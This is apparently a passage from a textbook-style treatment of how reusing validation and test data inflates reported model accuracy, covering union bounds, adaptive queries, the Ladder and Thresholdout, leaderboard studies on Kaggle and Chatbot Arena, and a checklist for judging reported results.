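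E R_v(ĥ_k̂) ≤ min R(ĥ_k) ≤ E R(ĥ_k̂).

The gap on the right is the average selection cost. The gap on the left affects only the reported number, and it can be large even when the selection cost is zero.

Suppose that 100 candidates err independently, each with risk 0.20, and that n_v = 1,000. All the candidates are equally good, so selection adds no excess risk. Each validation error has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/1,000) = 0.0126. The lowest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.51 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's validation error is about 0.168 on average. An ordinary 95% interval around 0.168 runs from 0.145 to 0.191, which excludes the true risk of 0.20.

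A short calculation bounds this optimism for any K. Let Z_k be the amount by which validation flatters candidate k, in standard errors, and treat it as a standard normal variable. For any t > 0, exp(t max Z_k) is at most the sum of the K terms exp(tZ_k), each of which has mean exp(t²/2). Since the exponential function is convex, exp(t E max Z_k) is at most K exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

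E max Z_k ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K). The winner's validation error is therefore too low by at most about √(2 ln K) standard errors on average. The table compares this bound with the exact value for independent candidates of equal risk 0.20.

| Candidates K | Average optimism in standard errors | √(2 ln K) | Winner's apparent error, n_v = 1,000 |
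|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.181 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.159 |

*Model Selection* points out that even with two such candidates, the lower of the two estimates is below the true value 75% of the time. The optimism is smaller when candidates make mostly the same mistakes or when their risks differ widely. If one candidate has risk 0.10 and the other 99 have risk 0.20, the first practically always wins, so the winner's validation error is right on average.

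### A third part or a wider interval

The learner can set aside a third part of the sample, the test part, and use it only to estimate the winner's error. Given the other two parts, the winner is a fixed predictor, so its number of errors on the test part follows a binomial distribution. *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) uses this distribution to bound the true error. With 200 errors on 1,000 test examples, the exact 95% interval for the true error runs from about 17.6% to 22.6%. The interval is valid only if the learner doesn't change the predictor after seeing the test error, since that would turn the test part into another validation part.

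Alternatively, the learner can report the validation error with an interval wide enough for all K candidates. For 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the margin is the 0.064 calculated earlier. The interval 0.168 ± 0.064 includes 0.20 and requires no further data.

The two remedies can be compared on the same 2,000 held-out examples. If the learner chooses on 1,000 and tests on the other 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.043 at 95% confidence. If it chooses on all 2,000 and widens the interval to cover K = 100 candidates, the margin is 0.046, and the choice is more reliable because it uses twice as much data. The two margins are equal when ln(2K/δ) = 2 ln(2/δ), or K = 2/δ, which is 40 candidates at 95% confidence. For a million candidates, the widened interval has a margin of 0.066.

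The wider interval requires an accurate count, K, of the candidates. With a test part, the learner doesn't need this count, because the guarantee holds however many candidates it tried and however it found them. This matters most when the learner did not list its candidates in advance.

### Candidates proposed after seeing earlier scores

People usually develop models by testing a predictor f_1 on the validation part, using its score to design f_2, and so on for k rounds. The later predictors therefore depend on the validation part, so the learner cannot simply set K = k in the union bound.

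*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows which predictors the union bound has to cover instead. If the learner's way of reacting to scores is fixed, its possible searches form a tree with f_1 at the root. Each predictor in the tree has one branch for every score it could receive on the validation part, and that branch leads to the predictor the learner would try next. The tree doesn't depend on the validation examples, which only determine the path the learner takes through it. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each predictor in the tree, and the union bound must include them all, even though the learner tests only those on one path.

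If each answer is yes or no, the tree contains 2^k − 1 predictors, so ln k becomes roughly k ln 2. If each answer is an exact score, each round has n_v + 1 possible answers, and the logarithm is about k ln n_v. For 100 queries with n_v = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| How the learner chose the 100 predictors | Margin |
|---|---|
| All fixed in advance | 0.064 |
| Each after yes-or-no answers about the earlier ones | 0.191 |
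| Each after exact scores for the earlier ones | 0.586 |

The last margin is useless, since a coin flip has a risk of 0.50. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the same principle for any analysis. If b bits describe everything the analyst has learned from the data so far, the chance that the next step gives a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2^b.

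### A vote that fits the validation labels

Blum and Hardt's "boosting attack" shows that the danger is real, even though upper bounds like these can be far too pessimistic. Suppose every label is a fair coin flip, so that every predictor has accuracy 1/2 on fresh examples.

1. Generate k predictors that label every input at random.
2. Ask for the validation accuracy of each one.
3. Keep those that score above 1/2.
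4. Submit the majority vote of the predictors that remain.

A random predictor's validation accuracy has mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n_v). Among those that score above 1/2, the average is about 1/2 + 0.40/√n_v. Each of these predictors therefore labels any given validation example correctly with slightly more than even probability. About k/2 of them remain, and they are right or wrong on that example independently of each other, so the vote is right on it with probability

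Φ( 0.56 √(k/n_v) ) ≈ 1/2 + 0.23 √(k/n_v),

with Φ as before. The approximation holds when k is small compared with n_v. On a fresh input, the predictors' labels are still unrelated to the truth, so the vote's true accuracy is 1/2.

The first k queries are fixed in advance, and only the vote depends on earlier scores. The table shows how much the vote adds for n_v = 1,000.

| Queries k | Best validation accuracy among the k | Validation accuracy of the vote | True accuracy |
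|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.540 | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.551 | 0.714 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.561 | 0.963 | 0.5 |

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. They copied the rules of Kaggle, a prediction contest site that reported scores to five decimal places. The public score became strongly biased as the number of submissions grew, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 1/2.

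### The reusable holdout

The attack works because the learner can tell from each score which side of 1/2 a predictor fell on. Dwork and colleagues limit what the learner can find out by allowing access to the held-out examples only through a method called Thresholdout. For each predictor, Thresholdout compares the average loss on the training part with that on the held-out part. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns a noisy score.

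This keeps the vote from working. A random predictor has an accuracy near 1/2 on both parts, so as long as the chance difference between its two accuracies stays below the threshold, the learner finds out only that they agree and can't tell which predictors to keep.

The proof uses differential privacy, a property of randomized methods which means that replacing one held-out example changes the probability of any set of answers only slightly. The answers then reveal little about individual examples, so a predictor built from them can't fit those examples closely. Thresholdout can reuse the same n_v held-out examples to correctly answer a number of queries exponential in n_v, as long as the learner overfits the training part at most on the order of n_v² times.

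The condition on overfitting is hard to remove. Other researchers had proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n_v² queries from an adversary that adapts to the answers and knows the true distribution.

### The Ladder

A contest requires an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder is designed for this weaker goal. If a submission beats the best displayed score by more than a step size η, the Ladder displays the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it displays the old score again.

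Because each new score is lower than the last by about η or more, there can be only about 1/η improvements. To describe a path through the tree, it is enough to list when the improvements happened and what the new scores were. The logarithm of the number of predictors in the tree is therefore about (1/η) ln(k/η), which grows only logarithmically with the number k of submissions. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give an error of order √(ln(k/η)/(ηn_v)), and rounding adds η. Balancing the two terms yields Blum and Hardt's guarantee. With high probability, the displayed score always differs from the lowest risk submitted so far by at most order

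( ln(k n_v) / n_v )^(1/3).

By comparison, the vote produces an error of order √(k/n_v) when the contest shows precise scores. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order √(ln k / n_v), even for a list fixed in advance.

The guarantee is numerically weak: with 4,000 labels, 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, even the best choice of η gives a bound of about 0.22. The method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step size by requiring each improvement to exceed one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under an attack adapted to the Ladder, its score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random predictors. They also recomputed the scores from a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed.

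The bound improves if the learner is told only whether each model beats the best so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) study this version of the Ladder in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, allowing up to 50 queries and seven improvements on 5,000 validation examples. About 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement, compared with 2^49 sequences of 49 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. With 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

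The Ladder protects less well against a participant with several accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), an error of ε with M accounts requires on the order of M/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyzes a similar weakness in contests with several criteria. If users can weight the criteria as they like, many submissions can be the best under some weighting, and each one releases new information. For a fixed number of criteria and a fixed accuracy, a test set of order ln k is enough for k submissions. Once the number of criteria is of order ln k, the necessary size rises to order √k. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria, using up to 32,768 random rules for sending each question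 to one of two models. The winner did not come first on held-out questions in 95% of the attacks when the feedback revealed every submission that no earlier one beat on all tasks, and in 49% when it revealed only new records for a single overall score.

### How much harm has reuse done?

Few people attack their own validation data, and early evidence on ordinary reuse was reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But models that did better on the old test set generally also did better on the new one, and the researchers attributed most of the drop to differences between the old and new images. That year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final scores in over 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence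 of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have offered several explanations. Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so there are fewer distinct candidates than it seems. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who react only to clear improvements in effect simulate the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful strategies can be described briefly. They had AI agents develop models for eight tasks, then gave fresh agents the training data and a strategy description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The fresh agents came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages. A strategy that depended on quirks of the validation examples would not fit into so few words.

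Bertran and colleagues also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data. Fresh agents with a 128-token description failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. They also failed at 6 of the other 64 stages, so the check gives some false alarms.

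In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how much choosing settings directly on the test part inflates reported accuracy. They trained 36,000 models, with eight architectures on each of five benchmarks and 30 random settings per run. The inflation was 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 to 2.8 points on three smaller language tasks. In 35 of the 40 cases, it was less than the ordinary variation between runs.

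When only one architecture used the test part and its rivals used the validation part, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. When all of them used the test part, only two neighbouring pairs swapped places, and the top architecture stayed the same on every benchmark. A similar upward shift in every score leaves the order intact. But Fregonara and colleagues drew the settings at random, regardless of earlier scores, so their results don't cover adaptive searches.

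### Leaderboards for language models

Leaderboards for language models have many close competitors and large rewards for coming first. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the top score. They draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, with replacement, rank the models on it, and measure how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on all tasks. They average this gap over many such samples and rescale it to the full number of tasks to get the correction.

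Over 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it lowered the top score among 173 models from 79.2% to 78.3%. The formula √(2 ln K) allows inflation of up to 5.8 points for 173 equally good models. The estimate of 0.9 points is much smaller, presumably because most of the models are clearly worse and the good ones tend to solve the same tasks. It is still larger than the median increase in the top score in 2025, which was 0.8 points over 13 increases.

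Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The average error of the top score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after.

A correction like this covers only the models that appear on the leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

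To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the scores' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but choosing the highest score turns such noise into an upward bias. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good and independent versions would then score about 20 points too high on average.

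Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how large the effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the inflation to disappear as new votes arrive. It also argues that choosing the best version is a real improvement if the versions truly differ.

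Fresh votes serve as a test part. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several versions privately. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in.

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions of a model a company tried or how similar they were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically convincing, depending on how strongly the versions' scores correlate. In their examples, 27 correlated versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, hidden selection was rarely the deciding problem, because 391 of 394 leads over the next-ranked model were too small to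 be statistically convincing even without any selection.

### Inspecting any metric at any time

After release, a team may monitor a fixed predictor on many metrics, such as its error rate for each group of users, and report whichever metric looks worst, at the time it looks worst. The predictor doesn't change, but the team chooses the metric and the time after seeing the data.

Shihab and Habib (2026), in *The Cost of Adaptivity*, determine the price of this freedom. They consider M independent metrics with normally distributed observations and intervals centred on the running average. If the team announces one metric and one time t in advance, a 95% interval has half-width 1.96/√t, in standard deviations of one observation. Intervals that hold for all metrics and all times up to T at once must be wider. Their squared half-width grows by a factor of order

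log M + log log T

when M and T are large.

The log log T term is small because an average changes little until the sample has grown by a constant factor. This leaves only about log T substantially different times to look, and so about M log T nearly independent chances for a misleading result. The square of the largest deviation grows like the logarithm of that number, as with the winner's optimism. The following table converts the simulated minimum widths into multiples of the ordinary half-width.

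| Last time T | 1 metric | 16 metrics | 256 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 2.24 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 2.09 | 2.43 |

Watching for a thousand times longer widens the intervals by less than 15%, while going from one metric to 256 widens them by about half. Ordinary 95% intervals, which aren't widened for either, contained the true value at most 0.6% of the time when Shihab and Habib always inspected the worst-looking of 10 or more metrics.

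They also monitored an image classifier on 10 classes while the images gradually became noisier. In all 200 runs, ordinary intervals raised a false alarm before the change. Intervals that allowed for repeated inspection raised no false alarms and detected the change every time, with a median delay of 7,156 images. The law does not cover every kind of data. In one test with 100 metrics, coverage fell to 88% when raw error counts replaced normal observations. The law also does not apply if the team changes the predictor in response to what it sees, because the new predictor then depends on the earlier data.

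### A checklist for a reported selection

1. Find out which examples produced the reported error. If they also served to choose the winner, the figure is probably too low, by up to about √(2 ln K) standard errors on average.
2. Ask for the number of candidates, including abandoned and private ones. Without a fresh test part, the interval has to allow for all of them.
3. Check whether the candidates were fixed in advance. If people or programs designed some of them after seeing scores, K alone is not enough, and a fresh test part is the simplest remedy.
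4. Compare the winner's lead over the runner-up with the standard error of the difference on the same examples. If the lead is small, the two may be equally good.
5. Make sure that all competitors had the same access to the comparison data. Choosing settings on the test part distorts a ranking most when only some competitors do it.
6. Look for test examples in the training data, including data that an outside supplier used. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some publicly available language models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. A test part that the learner has never touched can still be spoiled in this way.
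7. Confirm that the tested predictor is the one in use. If the learner retrained it on the whole sample afterwards, the reported error belongs to a different predictor.
8. If the report highlights one metric or one moment, ask who chose it and when. Someone who picked it after seeing the results needs the wider interval for all metrics and times.
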